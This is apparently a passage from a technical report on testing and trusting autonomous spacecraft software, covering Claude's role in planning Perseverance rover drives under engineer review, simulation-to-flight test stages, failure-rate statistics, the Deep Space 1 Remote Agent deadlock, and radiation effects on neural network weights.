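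A height map can also make soft sand look like safe, flat ground, and stopping protects a rover only if it stops before it is trapped. The Spirit rover became stuck in sand in 2009 and never drove again. It kept working for a time, but it could not tilt its solar panels towards the winter Sun, and NASA last heard from it in March 2010.

As a safeguard, the rover's software can compare how far the wheels have turned with how far the rover has moved, which it calculates from successive images. If the wheels turn far enough to travel one metre but the rover moves only 20 centimetres, the slip is 80%. The software can stop the drive when slip exceeds a fixed limit. Machine learning may help earlier by identifying sand before the rover reaches it. JPL's *SPOC* describes machine-learning programs that classify terrain in images, both for drivers on Earth and for software on a rover. A false warning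 usually leads to a detour, and if the program misses a patch of sand, the slip limit can still stop the rover.

### The Perseverance drives planned by Claude

For 28 years, people on Earth planned the routes of NASA's Mars rovers. In December 2025, JPL tested whether Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, could do part of this work for Perseverance. Claude ran on Earth and did not directly control the rover.

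According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the model analysed orbital images and data on the slope of the ground, identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous route with waypoints. JPL engineers had supplied it with data and guidance from years of rover driving. Anthropic says in *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* that Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, reviewed and revised its waypoints, and wrote the commands in the rover's own language.

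Engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. They used the simulation to predict the rover's positions and check for hazards along the route. Human drivers also reviewed the plans and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. In one narrow corridor, ground-level photographs showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than the orbital images did, and the drivers divided that part of the route more precisely than Claude had.

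Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. AutoNav was available to steer it around obstacles between the waypoints.

JPL says that Claude used the same imagery and data as human planners, but Anthropic says that it had not seen the ground-level photographs that led to the correction. People also prepared Claude's instructions and edited its plan, so JPL's description of a route planned without human route planners needs qualification. The drives show that Claude could produce a usable draft, but neither organisation published a comparison over many routes that would show whether its plans are as safe as those of experienced drivers. Anthropic reports that JPL's engineers estimate the method will halve planning time.

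### Why checking a plan before transmission reduces the trust needed

A bad route can harm the rover only if it passes the checks and the rover then follows it into danger. If p is the probability that the planner produces a dangerous route and m is the probability that the checks miss it, the probability of sending a dangerous route is

P = p × m

If one in ten of the planner's routes were dangerous and the checks missed one in a thousand of those, controllers would send the rover about one dangerous route for every 10,000 planned. The planner itself could be quite unreliable. Engineers would spend time finding its mistakes, but the rover would stay parked while they did.

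The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of m, which has to come from dangerous routes like those the planner produces. If the simulator uses the same terrain data as Claude, both may miss the same patch of sand. The ground-level photographs provided a more independent check because they contained information Claude did not have. Reviewers may also become less careful after seeing many good plans, particularly if managers use the time saved to schedule more drives.

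*AI will not pilot future spacecraft like a human captain* (Brown, 2026) separates the planner, the engineers' checks and the rover's onboard navigation into layers that people can verify in different ways. This arrangement is harder to maintain on longer drives. JPL hopes AI will help rovers drive kilometres at a time, and some of that ground may be out of view of the rover's cameras when engineers approve the route. If JPL later moves such a planner onto the rover, as one of its managers has suggested, the rover will have to do more of the checking itself.

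A landing cannot be paused in the same way. Engineers can approve a landing area and a map beforehand, but they cannot review a choice that the lander makes from images taken in its last minute of flight.

### Answers to the four questions

| Function | Worst failure | Time to harm | Can people step in? | Independent backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating altitude, speed and attitude during landing | Loss of the lander and any crew | Seconds to minutes | Not from Earth on Mars; rarely in time on the Moon | A different kind of sensor, with checks for impossible values |
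| Choosing the landing spot | The same | Seconds to minutes | Only by approving an area beforehand, unless a crew can take over | A map of known hazards, or a separate sensor that checks the chosen spot |
| Planning a drive on Earth | A trapped or overturned rover | None until the rover starts driving | Yes, before they send the commands | Simulation, human review and onboard hazard avoidance |
| Avoiding hazards during a drive | The same | Seconds on a steep slope; longer in sand | Usually only after the rover stops | Separate limits on tilt and wheel slip |

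A learned component is more useful for choosing a landing spot than for measuring altitude, which radar and lasers can do directly. Designers could let a neural network rank spots within an area that people had already approved, then have a laser scanner check the top-ranked one for rocks and slopes. The check would have to finish while the lander could still change course and had enough fuel to reach another spot, in case the scanner rejected the first.

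## Testing before launch and what it cannot show

Landing software gets only one attempt, so engineers have to gather most of their evidence about it on Earth. They usually begin with a simulation and replace its parts one by one with real equipment. Each stage can expose mistakes that the previous one missed. But no ground test reproduces all the conditions of flight, and the most realistic tests are too slow and expensive to repeat often.

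### From simulation to flight

Hobbs and colleagues describe a sequence of tests for learned controllers that starts with simulation. A simple simulator uses textbook equations for orbits and rotation, and a computer can run it thousands of times. A more detailed one adds the properties of a particular spacecraft, such as its mass and the strength of its wheels.

In processor-in-the-loop testing, the control software runs on the kind of computer that will fly, while another computer simulates the spacecraft. Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds real equipment, such as the electronics that drive the wheels. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control*, El Hariry, Cini and colleagues (2025) tested simulation-trained networks on representative hardware and found that the networks could perform well if developers took adequate precautions.

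Robotic emulation adds physical movement. At a laboratory in El Segundo, California, the Aerospace Corporation mounts two mock satellites on robotic arms. The arms follow paths from a simulation to test whether a sensor can track markers. These tests are most useful for docking, refuelling and removing debris, where a design flaw may appear only when two objects touch.

The last stage is flight, which some projects never reach. Djebko and colleagues note that the learned controller meant for OPS-SAT got only as far as simulation and ground tests of full control.

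| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal | What stays unreal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The control software | Bad decisions in thousands of situations | Everything else |
| Processor in the loop | The flight computer as well | Slow calculations, and messages that arrive late or in the wrong form | Sensors, wheels, thrusters and motion |
| Hardware in the loop | Some of the spacecraft's other equipment | Delays, electrical noise and faulty connections | Most of the motion, and the conditions of space |
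| Robotic emulation | Movement, and often cameras and contact | Lost tracking, or latches that jam | Weightlessness, vacuum and natural sunlight |
| Flight | Everything | Problems that the ground tests missed | Situations and years of use that the test does not cover |

Weightlessness is especially hard to imitate. A model floating on a cushion of air can slide and turn almost without friction, but only across a flat floor. A model suspended in water can move in every direction, but the water resists its movement. A robotic arm can reproduce the full motion of a spacecraft, but when it touches something, it must measure the force, calculate how a free-floating object would respond, and move accordingly. A short delay can make a soft contact look like a bounce.

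Vacuum chambers reproduce the airlessness and temperature swings of space, but objects inside them still have weight, and few chambers have room for a long approach. Lamps can imitate direct sunlight, but laboratory walls reflect some of the light into shadows that would be black in orbit. Such differences affect networks that navigate by camera, as the docking tests with rendered images and photographs showed.

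A chamber test may last a few weeks, while a satellite may have to work for ten years as its bearings wear and its sensors drift. Engineers can age individual parts by running them hard or heating them, but they cannot run the whole spacecraft through its life before launch.

Hobbs and colleagues also recommend tests with the people who will operate the system. These tests can show whether operators understand what the software is doing and can take control from it. The test equipment can later help train operators to recognise normal behaviour.

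### Why recorded data cannot test a controller

Engineers often test software by playing back recorded sensor data and checking the output. This is a reasonable test for a fault detector that only sends alarms. It does not work for a controller, because the controller's commands change what the sensors measure next. The recorded measurements reflect the commands of whatever controller was running at the time.

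Suppose a satellite's old controller reduces the pointing error by 10% every second, while a new network increases it by 10%. Engineers test the network on a recording of the old controller in which the error never exceeds one degree. The network's commands look only slightly wrong, because at each step they would produce an error at most 0.2 degrees larger than the old controller's. These differences don't accumulate, because the network's next input comes from the recording.

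In a closed-loop test, the simulated satellite obeys the network, so its mistakes accumulate. An initial error of one degree grows in 40 seconds to

1° × 1.1⁴⁰ ≈ 45°

Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) similarly point out in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* that, for a network that steers by camera, even a guarantee that it tolerates small changes to a given image does not cover what happens over a series of images and commands. Hobbs and colleagues therefore call for closed-loop tests at every stage.

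### The US CubeSat campaign

Hobbs and colleagues applied their method to a neural network for a 6U CubeSat, a satellite with the volume of six standard units. The network had to keep a sensor pointed in a set direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. These goals could conflict because the angle between the Sun and the target direction changed as the satellite circled Earth. The network chose where to point, and the attitude control system turned the satellite.

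The team trained the network on a textbook model and ran thousands of tests with that model. They then used a more detailed model of the satellite, and after that ran ten tests with the flight processor and eight with a twin of the satellite's attitude control board. They skipped robotic emulation, mainly because the network did not have to interpret what a sensor saw.

The processor tests exposed two problems. The network issued commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns, so the team slowed the commands down. The team also found an error in the calculation of the pointing commands. Neither problem had shown up in thousands of simpler tests, which is a good reason to run the later stages even when the simulator models the satellite's motion well.

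In orbit, the network held the sensor near its target until the Sun came too close, then turned the sensor away. About 21 minutes into the test, it stopped meeting the requirement to point within 30 degrees of the target, but it kept the Sun outside the 45-degree limit. The simulated and actual attitudes usually differed by less than five degrees, with the largest differences while the satellite was settling after large turns.

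Hobbs and colleagues compared ground tests with a flight test after the flight, starting each ground test from the satellite's actual state when the flight test began. They conclude that ground testing can accurately predict behaviour in orbit, but acknowledge that an exact prediction is nearly impossible because nobody knows that starting state precisely beforehand. Before a flight, ground tests can give only trends and a range of likely results. Publishing such a range in advance and checking whether the flight results fell inside it would have been a stronger test. The comparison is still useful evidence that the models, including the simple one on which the network trained, represented the satellite's rotation well.

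The flight is probably the one the US Air Force Research Laboratory announced on 28 July 2026. AFRL (2026) describes a network, trained by reinforcement learning, that controlled a CubeSat's orientation within a single orbit and steered it away from hazardous conditions. Software that could detect or block bad decisions ran alongside it in shadow mode. Hobbs and colleagues describe the same kind of satellite, network and safety software, and their paper has an AFRL release number. But neither AFRL nor Hobbs and colleagues name the satellite or refer to the other's account, so the match is an inference. *Toward Trusted Onboard AI* (Whitney and Melville, 2025) describes a separate project that developed a learned agent for a smaller 3U CubeSat.

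### How many successful tests are enough

Eight successful tests on real hardware may sound convincing, but they say little about rare failures. If a controller fails in a fraction p of independent tests, its chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For eight tests, p is about 31%. A controller that fails almost a third of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all eight.

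| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The true failure rate may be much lower than the figure in the table, but the tests alone can't show it. After a large number of runs, n, with no failures, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n, so showing a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many runs. If one run fails, testers need about 47,000 runs instead of 30,000 to show a rate below 1 in 10,000.

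Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is not especially strict. A satellite that turns ten times a day for five years makes about 18,000 turns, so at that rate it would fail about twice. Yet if each hardware test lasts one 95-minute orbit, 30,000 tests would take more than five years of continuous running on one test bench.

The calculation also assumes every run tests the same software under conditions like those in flight. The CubeSat team revised its software as it learned from the tests, so even if all 18 processor and hardware runs had succeeded, they could not all count as evidence for the final version. A network that kept learning in orbit would make this problem worse, because it would soon differ from the version engineers had tested. Hobbs and colleagues' method does not cover the verification of such networks.

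### When every simulation shares the same mistake

A fast computer can complete 30,000 simulated runs overnight if each takes about a second. However, the result then describes the simulated spacecraft. Let p be the network's failure rate when the simulator is right, q the probability that it is wrong in a way that matters, and f the failure rate in that case. The failure rate in flight is then

P = (1 − q) × p + q × f

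If q is 1% and f is 50%, P would be 0.5%, or 1 in 200, even if the network never failed when the simulator was right. More runs of the same simulator improve the estimate of p but provide no information about q. For example, running the simulator for the DART rendezvous mission a million times would only have repeated its false assumption that a navigation receiver measured speed perfectly.

An inaccurate simulator does not always lead to failure. The LeLaR network worked in orbit although its simulator left out the slow start of the reaction wheels. Engineers can make success more likely by varying uncertain properties in the simulator, such as mass and sensor noise, but this helps only with the uncertainties they have thought of. They can learn more from a second model built by another team. For example, NASA's model of Schiaparelli's parachute produced many cases of the violent motion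 that the mission's own simulator missed.

Engineers can also search for failures instead of waiting for random runs to produce them. In combinatorial testing, they choose a small set of runs that covers many combinations of settings. Ten settings with five values each have almost ten million combinations, but a few dozen runs can include every pair of values at least once. In adaptive stress testing, a search program disturbs the simulated system step by step and looks for the most likely series of disturbances that causes a failure. When Julian and colleagues tested a network that steered an aircraft on the ground, this method found failures with more likely disturbances than the methods they compared it with.

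Hobbs and colleagues used both kinds of testing on the CubeSat network's simple model. Such searches are good at finding weaknesses, but testers cannot use the results in the failure-rate formula because they chose the cases deliberately. Testers who find no failure may also have searched in the wrong places.

### How Remote Agent stopped on Deep Space 1

Some errors depend on timing, so the same software may pass a test a thousand times and then fail. In May 1999 NASA gave an AI program called Remote Agent control of Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology. Remote Agent had three parts, none of them learned: a planner that turned goals into a schedule, an executive program that carried out the schedule, and a program that diagnosed faults using a model of the spacecraft.

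*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the team preparing the experiment could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of the most realistic testbeds. At that pace, 30,000 tests would have taken 230 years. The team therefore tried hundreds of variations on cheaper testbeds, some of which ran seven times faster than real time, and fixed more than 800 bugs in six months. They reserved the most realistic testbeds for the expected course of the experiment and a few safety checks.

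Combinatorial tests found most of the 211 problems reported in the planner during 1998, but the tests had two weaknesses. The team had assumed that turning the spacecraft took at most 20 minutes, but some turns took over an hour. The tests were also designed to cover pairs, so they could not reliably find a problem that arose only for certain combinations of three durations. As the flight approached, the team became reluctant to fix bugs because each change would require more testing. A review board rejected six of the last ten proposed changes.

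Remote Agent took control on 17 May. The next morning, engineers noticed that it had failed to turn off the ion engine, as JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* recounts. Two tasks in the software were each waiting for the other, a condition called a deadlock:

1. Task A checked for a new signal from task B, found none, and prepared to wait for one.
2. Before A began to wait, B sent its signal.
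3. A began waiting for the signal it had just missed.
4. B was waiting for a signal that A would send only after it woke up.

The programmers could have prevented the deadlock with a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that the deadlock had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system-level testing. Nayak and colleagues add that the tasks had raced each other thousands of times on the ground without it. Even thousands of races can miss a rare deadlock. For example, if each race had a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing one, there would be a better than even chance of seeing none in 3,000 races. The timing on the spacecraft may also have made the deadlock more likely than it was on the ground.

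The spacecraft was in no apparent danger, and either controllers or its fault protection could have shut Remote Agent down with a single command. The team found the cause that day and wrote a fix, but the mission chose not to upload it because it needed more testing and the deadlock seemed very unlikely to recur. On Friday the team ran the old code through a new six-hour scenario. Despite another problem in the supporting software, Remote Agent completed the remaining 30% of its objectives.

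NASA already had a method that could find this kind of error. In 1997 Havelund and colleagues examined another part of the executive with a model checker, a program that explores every order in which tasks can run. They found five errors, one with the same pattern as the later deadlock. After that study ended, programmers wrote the code that failed in flight.

After the deadlock, the group tested whether its methods could have caught it. NASA's flight team gave them the source code on a Friday without telling them where the error was, and by Sunday they had reproduced the error. It helped that several of them recognised the pattern from 1997 and that they knew the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive.

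### What a proof can cover

Model checking can cover every possible order of events, but only in a model small enough to search. In the 1997 study, Havelund and colleagues reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model with a limited number of tasks. A search took no more than 20 seconds, but building the model took 12 person-weeks. They did not prove that the model preserved every error in the original code.

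Formal verification of a neural network replaces individual tests with a mathematical proof. A typical proof shows that, for every input x in a set X, the network's output N(x) lies in a safe set Y. For example, it might show that the network never commands more than a certain torque if the pointing error is below ten degrees and the satellite is turning slower than one degree per second. Such a proof covers infinitely many inputs, which testing them one at a time cannot do.

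The difficulty comes from the number of possible combinations of active nodes. In many networks, a node outputs zero if its input is negative and is active, passing the input on unchanged, if it is positive. For any given set of active nodes, the network reduces to a simple linear formula. But a network with two layers of 64 nodes has up to 2¹²⁸ such sets, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Most never occur, and verification programs can rule out large groups at once, but in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

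A faster method calculates a range of possible values for each node instead of examining every pattern. These ranges may be too wide. Suppose two nodes always output the same number, between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a program that tracks only the ranges will calculate a range of −1 to 1. Such a program never misses a dangerous output, but it may fail to prove that a safe network is safe.

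Excess width matters more in a closed loop because it compounds. To prove that a satellite stays safe, the program must calculate every state the satellite could reach after one command, then use all of those states as the starting point for the next. If excess width adds 10% to the range at each step, the range is 117 times too wide after 50 steps. A satellite that sends one command a second goes through 5,700 steps in a 95-minute orbit.

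Splitting the starting range into smaller pieces gives tighter results, but the number of pieces rises quickly. Three angles, three rotation rates and three wheel speeds, each divided into ten parts, give a billion pieces. The LeLaR network had 39 inputs, although many were closely related. Complete proofs of closed-loop behaviour are therefore practical mainly for small networks, few changing quantities and short periods.

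Networks that process images are even harder to verify, because engineers can define a range of rotation rates exactly but cannot write down every picture that a camera might take of a satellite in sunlight. Julian and colleagues consider formal verification intractable for networks that use natural images in the physical world. Kenneth Stewart of the US Naval Research Laboratory goes further in GovCIO Media's *NRL Demonstrates First Reinforcement Learning Robot Control in Space*, saying there are no good ways to prove mathematically that reinforcement-learning algorithms work correctly. His statement is too broad if engineers only need to prove a limited claim about a small network, but it is reasonable for a controller that must handle a whole mission.

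A proof also depends on its assumptions. Schiaparelli's team expected the signal from its overloaded sensor to last 15 milliseconds. A proof based on that figure could have been mathematically correct and still missed the error that caused the crash.

### What cars and aircraft can learn from use

Makers of self-driving cars face the same statistical problem, but they can collect evidence faster. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven on US roads. A driverless fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. Ten thousand cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover that distance in just over eight months. Minor crashes are much more common than deaths, so they provide useful statistics sooner.

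Engineers can also bring a damaged car back to a workshop, inspect its sensors and return to the same junction to reproduce the failure. If the software cannot determine what to do, it can often stop the car at the roadside, although stopping is not always safe. A spacecraft on its final approach to a landing cannot stop.

Aircraft cannot stop in mid-air either, but test pilots can work up gradually from easy manoeuvres to harder ones and take over if the software goes wrong. In July 2026 AFRL announced that the VENOM programme, which uses F-16 fighters, had progressed to piloted flights and autonomy tests. Mechanics can inspect an aircraft after each flight, and investigators can often recover its recorders after a crash. AstroForge had no wreckage to examine and too little telemetry to find out why it lost its Odin spacecraft.

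Statistics alone cannot prove airliners are safe either. Civil aviation rules aim to keep each type of catastrophic failure below about one per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, so regulators also rely on the design process, analysis and backups. But aviation has a clear advantage over spaceflight in finding unexpected faults and correcting them across a fleet. Glen Henshaw, also of the Naval Research Laboratory, told GovCIO Media that nearly all spacecraft are "never touched again" once they reach orbit. He hopes robots will eventually let people maintain spacecraft as they do ships and aircraft.

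### Good models, large fleets and tests in orbit

One reply is that orbit is much simpler than a city street, since it has no pedestrians and engineers have used the same equations for gravity and rotation for decades. The CubeSat results support this, as even the textbook model matched the flight closely. The argument is strong for routine attitude control but weaker for docking, where contact and sunlight matter, and for parachute descent through an atmosphere. It also barely applies to software connections and timing, where the CubeSat team found its errors and Remote Agent failed.

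Large satellite constellations can provide the many test runs that single missions lack. If 1,000 satellites each made 15 test turns a day, they would complete 30,000 in two days. An operator could install a new controller on a few satellites first and expand the trial if it worked. Losing one small satellite would be acceptable if it prevented the same failure in the rest.

However, the turns would not be fully independent, because satellites of the same design share weaknesses and a solar storm could affect many of them at once. A thousand satellites flying for a month provide 83 satellite-years of experience, but none of it shows how a controller handles five-year-old bearings. The results may also apply poorly to a different spacecraft. Airbus found that an attitude-sensor model performed worse when the team moved it to another satellite in the same constellation.

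The International Space Station offers real weightlessness with people nearby. On 27 May 2025, researchers at the Naval Research Laboratory tested a learned controller there on Astrobee, a free-flying robot. GovCIO Media reports that the team prepared the test in three months and that it covered undocking, moving, turning and docking. They trained the controller in thousands of parallel simulations with different masses, friction and lighting, and penalised high speeds. They then tested it with NASA's simulators and on ground equipment at its Ames Research Center.

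During the flight test, the software could return control to Astrobee's standard controller if the robot strayed too far from its intended position or orientation. This made the experiment much safer than giving the network control of an entire satellite. The test was still limited because Astrobee uses fans to move through the station's air, under indoor lighting and at a comfortable temperature, while a satellite uses different equipment in vacuum and sunlight. The researchers hope to fly a learned controller on a CubeSat or another small spacecraft next, and Stewart says chances to try new algorithms on spacecraft are rare.

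Engineers can test Astrobee's docking repeatedly, but they have no comparable laboratory for a complete Mars landing. Only about ten spacecraft have landed on Mars and worked there, and they used several designs. Even ten successful landings in a row by one new system would not be enough to rule out a failure rate of 26%.

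## Radiation, ageing hardware and small flight computers

Even perfect ground tests would only show how a spacecraft performs in its condition at launch. In flight, radiation can change the numbers that make up a neural network, and the sensors that supply its inputs age. The flight computer may also be much slower than the one developers used to train the network.

### What radiation does to a chip

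Fast particles reach a spacecraft from the Sun and from outside the solar system, and Earth's magnetic field traps others in belts around the planet. A particle that passes through a chip leaves a trail of electric charge, which can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Engineers call this a single-event upset. It does no lasting damage to the memory, and writing the correct value again fixes the error. One particle can also flip several neighbouring bits, especially in chips with smaller parts.

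In a latch-up, a particle opens an unintended path for current through the chip. The chip can burn out unless a protective circuit cuts the power, which clears the fault but also restarts the computer. A spacecraft closing on its docking target at 10 centimetres per second travels six metres without guidance if its navigation computer takes a minute to restart.

As a chip slowly absorbs radiation, charge collects in its insulating layers until transistors leak current or stop switching properly. Engineers measure this cumulative dose in rads, a unit of absorbed energy. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) estimates a dose of about 750 rads over five years for a well-shielded computer in one low orbit. In radiation tests of Google's Trillium TPU, a chip for neural networks, the main memory was most sensitive to dose. Single particles mostly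 affected the logic and on-chip memory, usually causing wrong results with no error report.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing*, are more concerned about upsets, which can go unnoticed, than about latch-up and dose, which they consider relatively easy to handle because the hardware can detect them.

### How many bits flip in a day

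The expected number of upsets is

upsets per day = number of bits × upsets per bit per day

Wang and colleagues cite a rate of 4.76 × 10⁻⁷ upsets per bit per day, measured on the ocean-monitoring satellite JASON-2. At that rate, a one-megabyte network, which has eight million bits, would have about 3.8 upsets a day.

The Sun-watching spacecraft SOHO provides a second measurement from outside Earth's magnetic protection. Curdt and Fleck (2015), in *Solar and Galactic Cosmic Rays observed by SOHO*, report 0.5 to 1.3 upsets a minute in a two-gigabit memory. Newer memory chips with 28-nanometre features can have a far lower upset rate, according to figures cited in *Safe-NEureka* (2026).

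| Memory and place | Upsets per bit per day | Upsets in a one-megabyte network |
|---|---|---|
| SOHO, 1990s memory, 1.5 million kilometres from Earth | 3.4 to 8.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 to 7 a day |
| JASON-2, 1,336 kilometres up | 4.76 × 10⁻⁷ | About 4 a day |
| 28-nanometre memory, geostationary orbit | 4.66 × 10⁻⁹ | One every 27 days |
| Estimate for low Earth orbit | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | One every 250 days |

The highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of more than 1,000, so designers need a figure for their own chip and orbit. The number of upsets also rises with the amount of memory used. At JASON-2's rate, a 20-kilobyte attitude controller would have one upset every 13 days and a 20-megabyte image network about 76 a day.

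Long-term averages also understate upset rates during solar storms. On 14 July 2000, during one such storm, SOHO's memory averaged 33 upsets a minute and peaked at 80. A one-megabyte neural network stored in the same memory would have had about 180 upsets that day.

### What a flip does to a weight

Many networks store each weight as a 32-bit number, with one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent E and 23 for a fraction F. Apart from some special cases, its size is

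2^(E − 127) × (1 + F)

For a weight of 0.5, E is 126 and F is 0. The top exponent bit, which is worth 128, is 0. If a particle flips it, E becomes 254 and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the last fraction bit would change the weight by only 0.00000006.

A trained weight is nearly always smaller than 2, so its top exponent bit is 0, and flipping that bit makes the weight enormous or invalid. Each 32-bit weight has one such bit, so at JASON-2's bit-flip rate, a one-megabyte network would have one of these flips about every eight days.

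Engineers can limit the damage by quantizing the network, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. An 8-bit integer weight can only range from −128 to 127. If 128 steps represent 1, then 0.5 is stored as 64. Flipping the top bit turns 64 into −64, or −0.5, a change of 128 steps, which is the largest a single flip can cause. The network also needs only a quarter of the memory it would need with 32-bit weights, so it has a quarter as many upsets at the same rate per bit.

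The damage from a flipped bit still depends on the bit's position. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, flipped single bits in six small 8-bit networks. The top bit accounted for 55.5% of the damage, the next bit for 31.6%, and the other six together for 12.8%.

The effect of a bit flip also depends on which layer the weight is in. Wang and colleagues simulated an image network's memory and flipped its bits one by one. The most sensitive bits were mainly in the first few layers, whose errors pass through all the later ones, and in some middle layers. A single flip made another network miss or misidentify objects.

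They also injected 100 errors at a time. Flipping bits in the network at random reduced accuracy by about 1%, but single-bit errors placed according to a model of radiation in real memory reduced it by 31% to 56%. When the errors included clusters of neighbouring bits, accuracy fell by 48% to 96%. A test that flips random bits may therefore badly underestimate the danger from radiation.

### Why a wrong answer can look normal

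An upset in ordinary code often crashes the program, and a timer can then restart the computer. A neural network usually performs the same multiplications and additions whatever its weights are, so a corrupted weight changes the answer but the program keeps running on schedule.

Some bit flips also have no effect until a particular input arrives. If a node outputs zero, its connection to the next node adds nothing, even if a flip has made the weight enormous. The network may work correctly for days, then fail when sunlight hits the camera from a new angle and activates that node.

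*Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026) describes a silent failure in an image classifier running on an unprotected commercial chip in a particle beam. The team gave the classifier images from a pool of ten. In one event, it assigned 39 inputs in a row to a class that was not in the pool. It still ran at normal speed, and the system log, a limited memory test and power samples showed nothing wrong.

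The team could recognise the error because they knew the right answers. A spacecraft could similarly test its network regularly on stored inputs with known outputs. This would catch a lasting fault that affects those inputs, but could easily miss a brief miscalculation.

### Defences and their costs

Radiation-hardened processors are designed and manufactured to resist upsets and cumulative dose. Hobbs and colleagues note in their account of the STARS programme that these processors are often a decade or more behind computers on Earth in processing power. Radiation-tolerant processors are usually faster but may make more errors and wear out sooner. Commercial chips are the fastest and cost about a tenth as much as specialised space hardware, but they are not guaranteed to withstand radiation.

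Designers can also run three copies of a computer and use the answer that at least two agree on. If each copy gives a wrong answer with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.001, this is about three in a million. Voting across three processors requires roughly three times the hardware and power, which a small satellite may not have. Running the calculation three times on one processor saves hardware but takes three times as long. Voting also cannot correct a mistake the network learned in training.

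Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that reveal which bit has flipped. A common version adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, or 12.5% more memory. It corrects one flip in each group and detects two, but it can misidentify three flips as one and change a correct bit. Error-correcting memory protects stored data but not the calculations that use them. Many commercial computers do not have it.

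The computer has to correct its memory often enough to fix one flipped bit before another flips in the same group. SOHO checks each 16-bit word of its memory every 29 minutes. At one upset a minute, 29 upsets fall among 134 million words between checks. The chance that two hit the same word is about three in a million, so this would happen roughly once in 18 years. If SOHO checked only once a month, about seven words would have two errors by the time of each check. SOHO also stores each bit of a word on a different chip, so a particle that damages several bits on one chip damages at most one bit in any word.

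Reloading weights from a protected master copy takes fewer resources than voting and needs no special memory for the working copy. FUSE, an ultraviolet space telescope, used this approach for ordinary code. Sahnow reports in *On-Orbit Performance of the Far Ultraviolet Spectroscopic Explorer (FUSE) Satellite* that particles corrupted the code in each detector's memory about once every three days, and the flight computer reloaded it each time. About once a month, an upset in a more important part of the memory restarted a detector and switched off its high voltage, and the detector typically lost a day of data.

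Reloading the weights shortens an error but does not prevent it. Suppose a controller issues one command a second and reloads its weights every hour. A damaged weight then stays in use for half an hour on average, or 1,800 commands. Reloading every minute reduces the average to 30 seconds, or 30 commands. Even that could be too long, since reaction wheels can spin a small satellite past its safe limit in seconds.

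*AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends adjusting how often a satellite checks its memory to the risk in each part of its orbit. The satellite could check more often over the South Atlantic, where the inner radiation belt comes closest to Earth and most of FUSE's upsets occurred.

### A network that repairs its own weights

Ma and Bloom try to repair damaged 8-bit weights without a spare copy. During training, they push each row of weights in the deeper layers towards a pattern that a program can approximate by adding together 32 fixed cosine waves. The program can calculate these waves from a formula, so it does not need to store them. The repair then has three steps:

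1. The program approximates the row with the 32 waves and compares each weight tᵢ with its approximation rᵢ.
2. It calculates a score for each weight, sᵢ = (tᵢ − rᵢ)² / max(t)², where max(t) is the size of the largest weight in the row. A score well above 0.35 marks the weight as damaged, provided that it also stands out from the rest of the row.
3. It sets the damaged weights aside, recalculates the approximation from the others and uses the result to fill the gaps.

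The program recalculates because the damaged weight distorted the first approximation. It applies a similar repair to the numbers that pass between layers.

Because of its scoring rule, the method is much worse at detecting flips in the second-highest bit than in the top bit. A flip in the top bit moves a weight by 128 steps, about the size of the largest weight in the row, so its score can approach 1. A flip in the next bit moves it by 64 steps, so its score is at most about 0.25. In one set of trained networks, the method detected about 77% of top-bit flips beyond its false-alarm rate but only 4% of flips in the next bit. It also flagged 9% of healthy rows, though this had little effect on accuracy.

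The team tested six networks with 18,000 to 70,000 weights on tasks such as predicting the remaining life of jet engines. None of the networks controlled a spacecraft. The team damaged between 0.05% and 100% of the weight bits, and about a third of the simulated particle strikes flipped more than one bit. The table gives the share of bits that had flipped when a network's typical error rose 5% above its undamaged level.

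| Task | Unprotected | Error-correcting memory | Self-healing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining life of jet engines | 2.3% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| Distance-related measurements of galaxies | 0.9% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Heat limit for boiling water in tubes | 0.06% | 0.19% | 0.22% |

The special training slightly reduced accuracy even without damage. The median increase in error was 0.3%, but in the boiling-water task it was 11.8%. Error-correcting memory usually did better than self-healing when no more than 1% of the bits were damaged, but self-healing did better under heavier damage, when several bit flips often fell in one group.

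That heavier damage is unlikely on a satellite that reloads its weights. At JASON-2's rate, it would take more than three and a half years without a reload to flip 0.06% of the bits. Self-healing is therefore more useful where radiation is extreme or a clean copy is unavailable. Repairing the weights this way once every 256 runs also makes the arithmetic take about 2.5 times as long for single inputs, and repairing them on every run makes it take about 130 times as long.

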